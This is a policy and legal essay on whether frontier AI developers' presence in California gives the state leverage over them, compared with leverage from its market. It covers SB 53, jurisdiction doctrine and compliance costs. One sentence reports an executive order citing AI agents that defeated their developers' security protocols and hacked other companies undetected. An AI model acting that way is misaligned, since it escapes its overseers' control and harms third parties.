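# Frontier AI Developers Headquartered in California as a Source of State Leverage

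## Where frontier AI developers are based and what California has enacted

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Only a handful of Western companies work at that level, and most of them direct the work from northern California, between San Francisco, Palo Alto and Mountain View. California does not make national policy, but these companies have worldwide reach, and their executives, researchers and offices in the state are subject to its courts, employment law and attorney general. In 2025 California also enacted a statute specifically for these companies, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

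### Who is in the Bay Area and who is not

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Headquarters | Main research staff | In the Bay Area? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco | Yes |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (parent: Alphabet) | London; Alphabet in Mountain View, California | London and Mountain View | Parent yes, laboratory partly |
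| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Menlo Park, with laboratories in other cities | Yes |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Starbase, Texas | Palo Alto, California, at the time of the merger | Headquarters no, research yes |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Redmond, with teams in the Bay Area and Europe | No |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Seattle, with a smaller laboratory in San Francisco | No |

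The research column is less precise than the headquarters column because US securities rules require listed companies to give the address of their principal executive offices, but no comparable rule requires them to publish how many researchers they have in each state.

A company's official headquarters address may not be where its staff work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, lists its principal executive offices at 548 Market Street, San Francisco, "PMB 90375". PMB usually stands for private mailbox. Anthropic's working offices are on Howard Street, in the same part of the city. CoStar News, which covers commercial property, reports that the company leased all of 300 Howard Street in January 2026, plans to make it the headquarters in 2027, and has taken space at 400 and 405 Howard Street in the meantime. Its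 offices once occupied less than 18,000 square feet in nearby Jackson Square.

OpenAI is growing both in San Francisco and abroad. *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a new lease on 115,000 square feet in San Francisco's financial district, enough for hundreds of employees. A month earlier, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) put the company's planned hiring in Ireland at 450 people. The Dublin plan shows that a company can add a laboratory elsewhere without moving its headquarters, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI is shifting away from California, because the two expansions look similar in size.

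SpaceX fits the pattern least neatly because it is formally based in Texas, though much of its AI research has been done in California. The rocket company acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Texas corporation with principal executive offices in Starbase, Texas, but gives a telephone number with a Los Angeles area code and directs copies to two company officials in Hawthorne, California. xAI had built its models from Palo Alto. Two months before the acquisition, the Governor of California (2025) was still claiming Musk and an unnamed company's "Global R&D headquarters" for the Bay Area.

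Google DeepMind, by contrast, began in London and still has its headquarters there, but its parent company directs it from Mountain View, where many of its researchers also work. Microsoft and Amazon are the clear exceptions. Both have offices and large sales in California but are run from Washington State. Four of the seven developers have their headquarters in California if Google DeepMind is counted with its parent. Counting by where the main research staff work adds SpaceX's AI division, for a total of five.

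### The "32 of the top 50" figure

State officials usually describe the concentration with a much larger number. The Governor of California's *California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies* (2025), a press release of March 12, is an early example and cites no ranking as its source. Governor Gavin Newsom's office repeated the figure that June in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). In September 2025, the office's *Californication of AI?* (2025) put the count at 33 of the top 50 "privately held" AI companies, a narrower category. A year later, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave it as 32 of the top 50 "private AI companies in the world".

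The word "private" suggests that the count comes from the AI 50, a list the business magazine *Forbes* publishes every April. *Top 10 AI startups from Forbes AI 50 List* (2025), from the brokerage Upstox, describes the list as covering the most promising privately held companies that use AI. Journalists had already used the list to measure California's position. Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023) reports that the state had more than 80 percent of the list's American members. The totals also nearly match, since AIxploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026) counts 33 companies headquartered in California on the April 2026 list, one more than the governor's order gives for the same year. The difference may only mean that the order reused older text. The state does not confirm the source in any of these documents, so the link to *Forbes* is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

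If the inference is right, the figure is weak evidence about frontier AI. A list of private companies leaves out publicly traded developers, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Two of those four are based in California, so in this respect the count understates the state's position. California's total could also fall by one without any company leaving the state, because Anthropic will no longer qualify once its shares trade publicly.

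The list is also too broad, because most of its members do not train frontier models. The 2025 edition included Databricks, which stores and analyzes data, and Crusoe, which builds infrastructure. People Matters, a trade outlet, describes the 2026 edition as spread across law, finance, healthcare, robotics and drug discovery, with a maker of presentation software among the newcomers. Each company counts equally in the total, although by Upstox's figures OpenAI had raised $63.92 billion by April 2025 and Crusoe $1.6 billion.

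Other measures give quite different results. In the September 2025 release, the Governor of California also reported that the Bay Area took 51 percent of American AI startup funding on Carta, a platform that companies use to manage their shares, in the year to mid-2025. The same release puts California's share of American AI job postings in 2024 at 15.7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for Texas. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* finds that 70 of the world's 500 most highly capitalized AI firms, or 14 percent, are in the city of San Francisco. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things, such as investment, hiring and the general health of the industry. But a state that wants to influence the most powerful AI systems needs to know which of the few companies that build them it can reach.

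The difference matters because people draw legal conclusions from the number. The law firm Mintz repeats the figure of 32 without a source in *Charting the Future of AI Governance* and reasons that it makes SB 53 "especially impactful". But SB 53 covers only developers that train models above a very high computing threshold, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the 32 companies fall outside the law. Its impact comes from the four or five developers in the table, and would be much the same if the other startups on the *Forbes* list were based in another state.

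### Four places a company can be

A company can be "in California" in several senses, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them. Anthropic is a useful example because almost every sense gives it a different location.

A company is formed under the law of the state where it incorporates. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so Delaware law, not California law, requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas.

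A company also has a principal place of business, the legal term for the place from which its officers direct it. Anthropic's is San Francisco. Executives and senior researchers usually work there, although the Dublin and Palo Alto examples show that research staff can be elsewhere.

A developer's computers are often somewhere other than where the company is incorporated or headquartered. Anthropic is a Delaware company managed from California. Augment Pulse's investor newsletter *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed From the Record* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The newsletter takes the figure from the public filing of SpaceX, a Texas corporation whose subsidiary xAI rents the data center to Anthropic.

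A large AI developer has customers in most of the world. California has many of them, but so do New York, Germany and Japan, and each of those governments can set conditions on sales to its residents whether or not the seller has an office there.

A proposed ballot measure, filed with the California Attorney General under the label "AI Worker Protection", would have regulated both frontier AI work done in California and the release of frontier systems to California users. It would have exempted activity wholly outside the state that had no material connection to California users, facilities or personnel. To count as a frontier AI company, a business needed either its principal research location in California or at least 100 people there who worked mainly on frontier AI. Such a test could cover a developer with a Texas headquarters and a Palo Alto laboratory, which a test based on headquarters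 alone would miss.

### What California has done since 2024

The state's record on frontier AI is short.

- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on frontier AI safety.
- **June 17, 2025:** An expert group convened by Newsom publishes its final report on frontier AI policy.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- **September 18, 2026:** Newsom issues Executive Order N-9-26, which asks for proposals to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.
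- **November 18, 2026:** The administration publishes its recommendations, among them a state power to order emergency shutdowns.

The concentration of AI companies in California has been used to argue both for restraint in regulating them and for state action. According to Mintz, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 he objected to its breadth and its strict enforcement, which included a "kill switch" for AI systems that went rogue, and argued that such rules could burden the state's leading AI companies while Silicon Valley was competing in a global race. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley called the state "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and saw in this a "unique opportunity" to support the technology while addressing its risks. SB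 53 built on the group's recommendations.

By September 2026 the governor had gone further, with an order citing AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. Because the order asks officials to study, among other things, a kill switch for frontier models, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described it as a revival of parts of the bill Newsom had rejected two years before. The order's opening recitals include the claim about 32 of the top 50 companies, using the industry's presence in California to support regulation, whereas in 2024 that presence had been an argument against it.

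SB 53 is in force, and in September 2026 Newsom signed two more statutes, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. The November proposals, which the administration published with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), have no legal force until the Legislature acts, which may happen soon. According to a CalMatters report carried in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the proposals, and Newsom plans another order to let agencies prepare in advance. A new Legislature takes office on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session. He has called the November report "a starting point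 that I will build on".

The September order shows why location might matter. In it, Newsom asked whether the state should require large frontier developers to accept independent verifiers "onsite in their labs". California could make this a condition of selling in the state and hope that a company in Seattle or London would comply to keep its customers. If the laboratory is on Howard Street, the state can also send someone there. The first method relies on the size of California's market, which has already spread its strict rules on other products far beyond the state, a pattern known as the California effect. The second relies on the company being there. Both are forms of leverage, the ability to make a company do something because refusing would be worse for it than complying. What can California make frontier developers do because they are based there that it could not make them do merely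 because they sell there? How much of that power would survive if they moved, or if the federal government objected?

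## Market access and company location as two sources of leverage

Market-access leverage comes from a state's control over sales to customers in the state, while headquarters leverage comes from a company's presence there. Most research on how California's rules spread concerns market access and treats a company's ability to move away as a reason why regulation fails. Headquarters leverage may therefore be weak, depending on what moving would cost and what the state wants to control.

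### The California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995) to describe how places with lax rules sometimes adopt the rules of stricter ones. The classic example is car exhaust. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, it allowed California to set tighter emission limits than the national ones. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level, again let California go further, and gave the other states a choice between the two standards. In 1994, twelve eastern states asked the federal government to let them adopt California's newest limits.

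In that history, other governments copied California, which scholars call the de jure form of the effect. In the de facto form, companies apply California's rule elsewhere although no other government requires it. Josephson's 2022 paper *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. A manufacturer could stop selling in California, label only the goods it sold there, or label everything. Labeling everything can be cheapest because the company doesn't have to predict which items will end up in California. Shoppers in other states then see the warnings too.

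Cars are an unusual case because California needs federal waivers under the Clean Air Act to set its own standards. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Congress rescinded the state's authority to ban gas-powered vehicles after 2035, following lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers. In September 2026, a federal judge provisionally blocked the Environmental Protection Agency from sending four more waivers to Congress for repeal. The carmakers asked Washington to remove the 2035 rule rather than give up their California customers, and any company facing a costly state rule can try the same.

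The evidence outside the American car market is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what industries in American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

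The difference between product and production standards may explain the contrast. A car has to meet the standards of the place where it is sold, whereas a factory mainly has to follow the rules of the state where it operates. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford notes that earlier scholars thought the California effect was largely absent for production standards, though she considers that view too narrow. The distinction matters for AI because many proposed safety rules concern how a laboratory tests, secures and oversees its models, which makes them closer to factory rules than to limits on car exhaust.

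### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that the "Brussels effect", the European Union's version of the pattern, occurs only when five conditions are all present: a large market, regulatory capacity, a preference for strict standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) writes that Vogel recognized market size and economies of scale in his theory but neglected regulatory capacity and inelasticity.

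A company weighs the value of access to a market against the cost of qualifying for it, so the same rule can influence one seller and not another. Bradford gives the example of a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did, because they sold heavily in Europe, but had almost no effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars there. California's economy is large enough to matter to most sellers. Josephson puts its output at $3.6 trillion in early 2022, the largest of any state.

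Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them, above all by shutting those companies out of the market. A preference for strict standards is necessary because only the strictest rule spreads beyond its own jurisdiction. A company that meets it usually satisfies laxer rules too, so it has no reason to adopt a second standard.

Once a company has decided to obey a rule in one market, whether the rule spreads to others depends on non-divisibility, the difficulty of splitting the business between markets. The obstacle can be legal, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can also be technical, as when Google cannot reliably tell which of its users are European, or economic, as when two production lines cost more than one. Some companies could maintain two standards but prefer not to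 tell customers in one market that they get the worse one.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung 2022) separates these choices more clearly than Bradford does. A company first decides whether to stay in the regulated market, and then whether to sell one product everywhere or two different ones. For AI, the second decision depends largely on how early in development the two versions must diverge. Adding a notice that tells users a chatbot is a machine takes very little work, so a company can easily do it in one state only. To follow a rule about training data in one state only, the company would have to train a second model.

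### Customers stay, but companies can move

A target is inelastic, in Bradford's sense, if it cannot escape a rule by moving. Consumers are the standard example. Californians will not leave the state because it regulates chatbots, so a company must either comply or give up their business. Capital is much more mobile. A company can incorporate elsewhere, a bank can move its trading to another financial center, and a shipping line can register its vessels in another country.

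Leverage based on a company's headquarters seems to fail this test. A developer that dislikes a rule on work done in San Francisco can do the work in Austin or Seattle and still sell to Californians. Josephson concludes that a rule triggered by building a model in California would be relatively easy to evade. OpenAI would probably relocate if a new office in another state cost less than compliance, and companies such as Google and Meta, which already have offices elsewhere, would find moving even easier.

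But several of Bradford's examples of mobility need little more than paperwork. A ship can sail the same route under a Liberian flag, and a company that reincorporates can keep its staff where they are. Moving a laboratory means moving researchers, some of whom may instead join a competitor nearby. Bradford also reports that, with some exceptions, businesses have not relocated in large numbers to escape pollution rules or high corporate taxes. Josephson likewise claims that OpenAI would leave only if leaving were cheaper. How elastic a target a company is therefore depends on how much a move would cost, and headquarters leverage increases with that cost.

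### A simple cost model

Suppose a company cares only about money and must either comply with a rule, stop selling in California, or move the regulated activity out of the state. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *m* the profit from California customers, and *r* the cost of moving the activity. All three are present values, which count future sums at what they are worth today.

If the rule applies to anyone who sells in California, a company can escape it only by giving up *m*, so it will comply as long as *c* is less than *m*. This is Bradford's comparison between market access and adjustment costs. If the rule applies only to work done in the state, the company can escape by paying *r* and keep its California customers, so it will comply as long as *c* is less than *r*. If either sales or presence triggers the rule, the company has to give up the customers and move the work to escape, so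 it will comply as long as *c* is less than *m* + *r*.

The next table illustrates this with *m* at $3 billion and *r* at $2 billion. The figures do not describe any real company.

| Cost of complying (*c*) | Rule tied to sales | Rule tied to presence | Rule triggered by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| $2.5 billion | Complies | Moves the activity | Complies |
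| $4 billion | Stops selling in California | Moves the activity | Complies |

If compliance costs $4 billion, neither connection to the state is strong enough alone to make the rule hold, but the two together are, until the cost reaches $5 billion. The middle row favors the sales rule only because the example sets *m* above *r*. For a young developer with few paying customers and a large San Francisco laboratory, *r* could exceed *m*, and a rule tied to presence would then be harder to escape than one tied to sales.

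A state can also lose the advantage through poor drafting. If a rule applies only to companies that both sell in California and work there, a company can escape it by giving up whichever is cheaper, so in the example the rule fails once compliance costs more than $2 billion. The proposed "AI Worker Protection" ballot measure had this weakness, because even its rules on releases to California users applied only to businesses with enough research presence in the state. A developer that moved enough of its researchers out of state would have escaped the whole measure and kept its customers.

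Siegmann and Anderljung's second decision fits into the same framework. If obeying a sales rule worldwide costs a company $1 billion, while building and maintaining a separate California version costs $1.5 billion, the company will comply everywhere, producing a California effect. If the two figures were reversed, it would comply only in California. The state has leverage in both cases because the company obeys the rule, but a California effect occurs only when the company also follows it outside the state.

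The model leaves out bargaining. A company knows its own costs better than the state does, and it has reason to exaggerate the cost of complying and understate the cost of moving. Legislators who believe the company may drop a rule that it would have obeyed. They may also soften the rule until complying is cheaper than leaving, since the state would lose jobs and tax revenue if the company left.

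Reputation can work in the state's favor. Bradford points out that some companies gain customers by associating themselves with high standards, which reduces the net cost of complying. A developer that publicly left California to avoid a safety rule might also lose customers and staff with no connection to the state. But a company that moved and blamed excessive regulation might win political allies elsewhere.

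Partial moves are probably the most serious omission. The relevant *r* is the cost of moving the activity that the rule covers, which may be far less than the cost of moving the company. Josephson observed in 2022 that Google listed no data centers in California but had them in Nevada and Oregon. Such a company could avoid a rule on training runs carried out in California at almost no cost. A rule on decisions that senior executives make in Mountain View would be harder to avoid, because the company would have to move the executives.

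Finally, a company can stay and break the rule. If the penalty is smaller than *c*, neither the value of the market nor the cost of moving will make a purely profit-seeking company comply. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the sums in the table. The law may still work, because its duties are light by comparison and, as Brookings notes, many of them require what the major companies already claimed to do. A rule that cost much more to follow would need much heavier penalties.

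### What each kind of leverage can reach

Market access gives a state power over products, wherever the seller is. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives two Californian examples: SB 1001, which governs automated communication with people in California, and SB 942, which covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. These laws apply equally to developers in London, Tokyo and San Francisco. This breadth is valuable to California because a rule limited to companies headquartered there would not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

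Market access gives a state less leverage over things that nobody sells. If a company trains a model and uses it only for its own research, the model has no customers, so California has no sale to forbid and *m* in the cost model is zero. Josephson quotes a passage from Bradford's 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, that makes the general point using human rights. The European Union can make signing a human rights treaty a condition of a trade agreement, but it has much more trouble enforcing the treaty among people who never enter its market than it has blocking a product that fails a standard.

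California could ban all sales by any developer whose internal research broke its rules. This would put all of the company's California profit at stake, including profit from products unrelated to the research. But if the laboratory were in another state or country, officials would still need to find out what was happening inside it. When the laboratory is in San Francisco, the researchers, managers and many of the records are in California, and the state can regulate the work itself before there is any product.

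SB 53 already covers some of what happens inside AI companies. According to Brookings, the safety frameworks that large developers publish must describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone stealing the model would need to copy. This duty applies whether or not the model ever reaches a customer.

Rules on a laboratory's conduct also spread differently. If California required a San Francisco developer to run a certain test before it finished training a model, customers in Ohio and Japan would receive the tested model too. The company would not have to choose between one version for everyone and a separate one for California, because it would do the work only once. Headquarters leverage can therefore affect a product's users worldwide without a California effect, but only if the company remains in the state, since a competitor in Seattle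 or London could skip the test.

### Josephson's forecasts for AI rules

Josephson applied Bradford's conditions to three kinds of rules California might adopt and estimated how likely each was to spread beyond the state through companies' own choices. The estimates were about 80 percent for rules on training data, 20 percent for rules based on the computing power used in training, and 80 percent for rules modeled on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

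The first rule would require safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Developers train large language models on web text, most of which does not indicate where its writer lives. A developer could not reliably remove Californians' data, even if it trained the model in New York or London. Because the data come in at the start of development, a separate version for California would also require training a second model. All five conditions therefore suggested that the rule would spread beyond California. In 2020, California voters had approved a stronger privacy law, which created an agency that could enforce such a rule.

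Josephson imagined a computing-power rule that would require certain safety features in any model trained with more than a set number of operations. A version based on where the training took place would fail because the training could move. Covering every model that entered California would solve that problem, but in about an hour of searching online, Josephson found no serious public support for regulating models by size. Josephson also thought a company might avoid the rule by selling Californians a less capable snapshot of the model, saved during training before it crossed the threshold.

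The third estimate rests on Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis of the European proposal. They expected its requirements for medical devices, hiring software and some general-purpose models to spread beyond Europe. They did not expect this of simple disclosure rules, because companies can comply with those by making a small change in one market. Josephson argued that a similar California law would spread for the same reasons and would reinforce the European one.

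The forecast for computing power has held up worst on political support. Josephson could not find any, but within about three years of the paper, California had enacted SB 53 with its computing threshold. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), New York will also require large developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, from January 1, 2027, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

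New York's law does not refute the 20 percent estimate, because Josephson was forecasting whether companies would extend California's rule voluntarily, not whether a second state would pass its own law. New York also may not have been copying California. Brookings notes that the RAISE Act passed the New York legislature in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

The snapshot problem looks less serious for SB 53 than for the rule Josephson imagined. SB 53 imposes duties on a developer that has trained a large enough model, even if it sells Californians only a weaker one. A safety framework posted online can be read in every state, so at least for published documents, it is hard for a company to comply only in California.

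Josephson comes close to treating company location as a separate source of leverage. Josephson observes that so much American AI development happens in Silicon Valley that a Californian rule would matter even if it never spread, and compares such a rule to Iowa regulating corn technology. But Josephson values the rule mainly as a signal to others and does not consider what California could compel its own companies to do.

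### Where commentators combine the two

Brookings argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard "because most major AI companies operate in California". It cites the California Consumer Privacy Act as a precedent, saying that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. But that law spread through market access, because companies everywhere wanted to serve Californians and found it inconvenient to treat them separately. Brookings also lists Microsoft, which is headquartered in Washington State, among the companies that SB 53 covers, so "operate" must mean something broader than having a head office in California.

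Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, written while an earlier California AI bill was pending, draws this distinction but does not maintain it. The article says that California's influence comes less from the companies based there than from the nature of the technologies it regulates, and correctly notes that privacy laws protect residents even when they act outside the state. It then says that in most cases companies cannot simply remove the development of large AI models from a state because of its regulations. This could be a claim about market access, meaning that a company cannot easily withhold an online model from one state, or a claim about headquarters leverage, meaning that laboratories cannot leave. Josephson's evidence on data centers contradicts the second claim for training, though it may still be right about researchers.

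It is also a mistake to treat market access as the only source of leverage. *Global AI Governance Overview* states as a general rule that California's AI laws apply based on the user's location, not where a company is registered. That is true of the two statutes it cites but not of SB 53, which defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained, without reference to users.

Suppose OpenAI moved all its staff and offices to Texas but kept its California customers. Its duties would stay the same under a law that works like the privacy act, but they would end once the move was complete under a law that depends on having staff or offices in California.

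## Legal powers that follow from a company's presence in California

California had power over companies in its territory long before it passed any law about AI. Its courts can hear claims against them and order them to change what they do, and its attorney general can demand their documents. A developer that sells to Californians but has no presence in the state faces many of the same powers. Presence matters most when a claim has no other connection to California, or when the state needs access to people and records inside the company.

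### Which claims California courts can hear

A court can bind a company only if it has authority over that company, called personal jurisdiction. California law lets the state's courts exercise as much of this authority as the US Constitution allows. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against the company, wherever the events took place, while a court with specific jurisdiction can hear only claims that arise from or relate to the company's contacts with the state, such as sales there.

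Large sales in a state do not create general jurisdiction there, as the US Supreme Court showed in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the country's military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. None of this had happened in California. The plaintiffs based jurisdiction on another subsidiary, which distributed Mercedes-Benz cars in the United States and was the largest supplier of luxury vehicles to the California market. That subsidiary's California sales made up 2.4 percent of Daimler's worldwide sales. The court held that Daimler would not be "at home" in California even if the subsidiary's activity there were attributed to it.

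A company is normally at home only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. The court reasoned that if sales were enough, every state where a company had sizable sales could hear claims against it from anywhere in the world. The plaintiffs' lawyer had accepted that, on their theory, a Polish driver injured in Poland could sue in California over the car's design. The court left room for exceptional cases, such as that of a Philippine mining company whose president ran it from Ohio during the Second World War.

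Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, so California's general jurisdiction over it depends on its headquarters. The US Supreme Court set the test for a company's principal place of business in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), in which two Californians had sued Hertz over wages. The lower courts treated Hertz as a California company because it did more business there than in any other state, with 273 of its 1,606 rental locations and about $811 million of its $4.371 billion revenue. The Supreme Court ruled that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its officers "direct, control, and coordinate" its activities. Hertz's evidence put that in New Jersey. The case concerned a federal statute about which lawsuits federal courts can hear, but courts generally use the same test for general jurisdiction.

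The court said judges should disregard a supposed nerve center that is only a mail drop or a bare office with a computer, and that listing an address on a securities form proves little by itself. Anthropic's mailbox address therefore matters much less than where its executives work. To escape California's general jurisdiction, a developer would have to move the people who direct the company, not just rent an office in Austin. The court acknowledged that companies whose officers work remotely from several places would be harder to classify.

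Jurisdiction can differ within one corporate group, as with SpaceX and its AI division, xAI. In a trade secrets complaint, xAI (2025) described itself as a Nevada corporation with its principal place of business in Palo Alto. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a complaint on behalf of a former xAI employee, relies on that location to sue xAI in California. It also names SpaceX, based in Texas, but its jurisdiction paragraph says only that SpaceX owns and controls xAI. Under *Daimler*, owning a California subsidiary is not enough for general jurisdiction over the parent. The claims could still support specific jurisdiction, because they concern a job in Palo Alto. MLex (2026) reports that SpaceX also contested general jurisdiction in Mississippi, telling a court that it was not "at home" there. That suit concerns noise from a power plant that serves nearby data centers.

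### When sales are enough

Specific jurisdiction covers most disputes between a developer and its California users. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian accused Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online stores, of installing tracking software on his device. According to Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Shopify could be sued in California because it had aimed its conduct at the state by extracting and commercially distributing Californians' data. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot company that knowingly collects Californians' conversations.

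The decision's reach is disputed. The law firm Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025) calls it an "outlier opinion" and says courts have been reluctant to find jurisdiction merely because a consumer used a service offered nationwide. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), is also critical. If the Supreme Court adopted a narrower rule, headquarters would matter more, because California courts would still have jurisdiction over companies based in the state.

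Specific jurisdiction also excludes many plaintiffs. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court considered claims by 86 Californians and 592 people from other states who said a blood-thinning drug had injured them. The manufacturer, based in New York, had sold nearly 187 million of the pills in California and had research laboratories there, but it had not developed the drug in them. The court held that the out-of-state plaintiffs could not sue in California because their claims had no link to the state. They would have had a much better argument if they had sued over work done in a California laboratory. A developer with a Texas headquarters and a Palo Alto laboratory is therefore more exposed to suits by out-of-state plaintiffs in California than one that has only customers there.

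California could try to narrow the gap by statute. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat a company's registration to do business there as consent to general jurisdiction. California does not attach this condition to registration. If it did, any developer that had to register could be sued there over events anywhere, though the companies would probably challenge the law on other constitutional grounds.

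Headquarters can also determine whether a case stays in state court. A company can often move a state-law suit to federal court if it and the plaintiffs are citizens of different states. The US Supreme Court explained in *Hertz* that a company is a citizen of the state where it has its principal place of business. OpenAI therefore cannot move a suit on this basis when all the plaintiffs are Californians, but a company based and incorporated in Texas can. Headquarters make no difference when the attorney general sues on behalf of California, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

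### Subpoenas, witnesses and documents

The attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before filing a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Rob Bonta had served one on OpenAI in an inquiry into incidents involving its AI models. If a recipient refuses, the attorney general can ask a California court to order compliance and then seek contempt penalties.

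A company generally has to produce records it controls, even if they are on a server in another state. But a court must first have jurisdiction over the company, and a company based elsewhere can contest that for months. It can also argue that records about work done in Texas have too little to do with its California sales.

California courts generally cannot compel someone who lives outside the state to come and testify. In 2011 a state appeals court applied this rule to Toyota employees in Japan, even though Toyota was a defendant in the case. Lawyers can still question such witnesses where they live. Nearly every American state has adopted some version of a uniform procedure under which a local court issues a subpoena to match one from the state where the lawsuit is pending.

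That procedure covers subpoenas issued under a court's authority, usually after a lawsuit has begun. An attorney general still deciding whether to sue may need other help from the witness's home state, and Texas officials might not want to give it. California's attorney general can directly subpoena current and former employees in San Francisco. Former employees can be especially useful because the company no longer controls their work. In a criminal investigation, police can also search a California office with a California warrant, which would not be valid at an office in Austin.

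A company headquartered in California may still not cooperate with a state investigation. In its later lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information and a few dozen redacted communications. The leverage that a company's headquarters gives the state in an investigation therefore depends partly on whether the state is willing to go to court over an incomplete answer.

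### Injunctions and contempt

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It binds the company rather than a place, so a California judge with jurisdiction over a developer can order it to change what it does in another state. The court keeps its authority if the company moves after the lawsuit has begun, so a developer that left for Texas in the middle of a case would still have to obey the resulting order.

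The location of a company's executives matters if the company disobeys a court order. The ordinary penalty for contempt in California is small, at most $1,000 and five days in jail for each act. But if someone refuses to do what the court has ordered, a judge can also jail them until they comply. This could apply to an executive who knows of the order and has the power to carry it out. California officers can arrest an executive in San Francisco but not in Austin.

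Money is easier to collect across state lines. A developer with many California customers probably has bank accounts or is owed money in the state, and a court can seize either. Other states must usually enforce a California money judgment, but they can refuse if it punishes an offense against the state instead of compensating a victim. Nevada's Supreme Court refused on this ground in 2011 to enforce a judgment that the city of Oakland had won against a billboard company. Texas courts could refuse to enforce civil penalties owed to California for the same reason.

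### Older laws that apply to AI companies

California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts can count violations by the number of misleading communications. The law applies to companies that sell in the state, even if they are based elsewhere. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based in New Jersey, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

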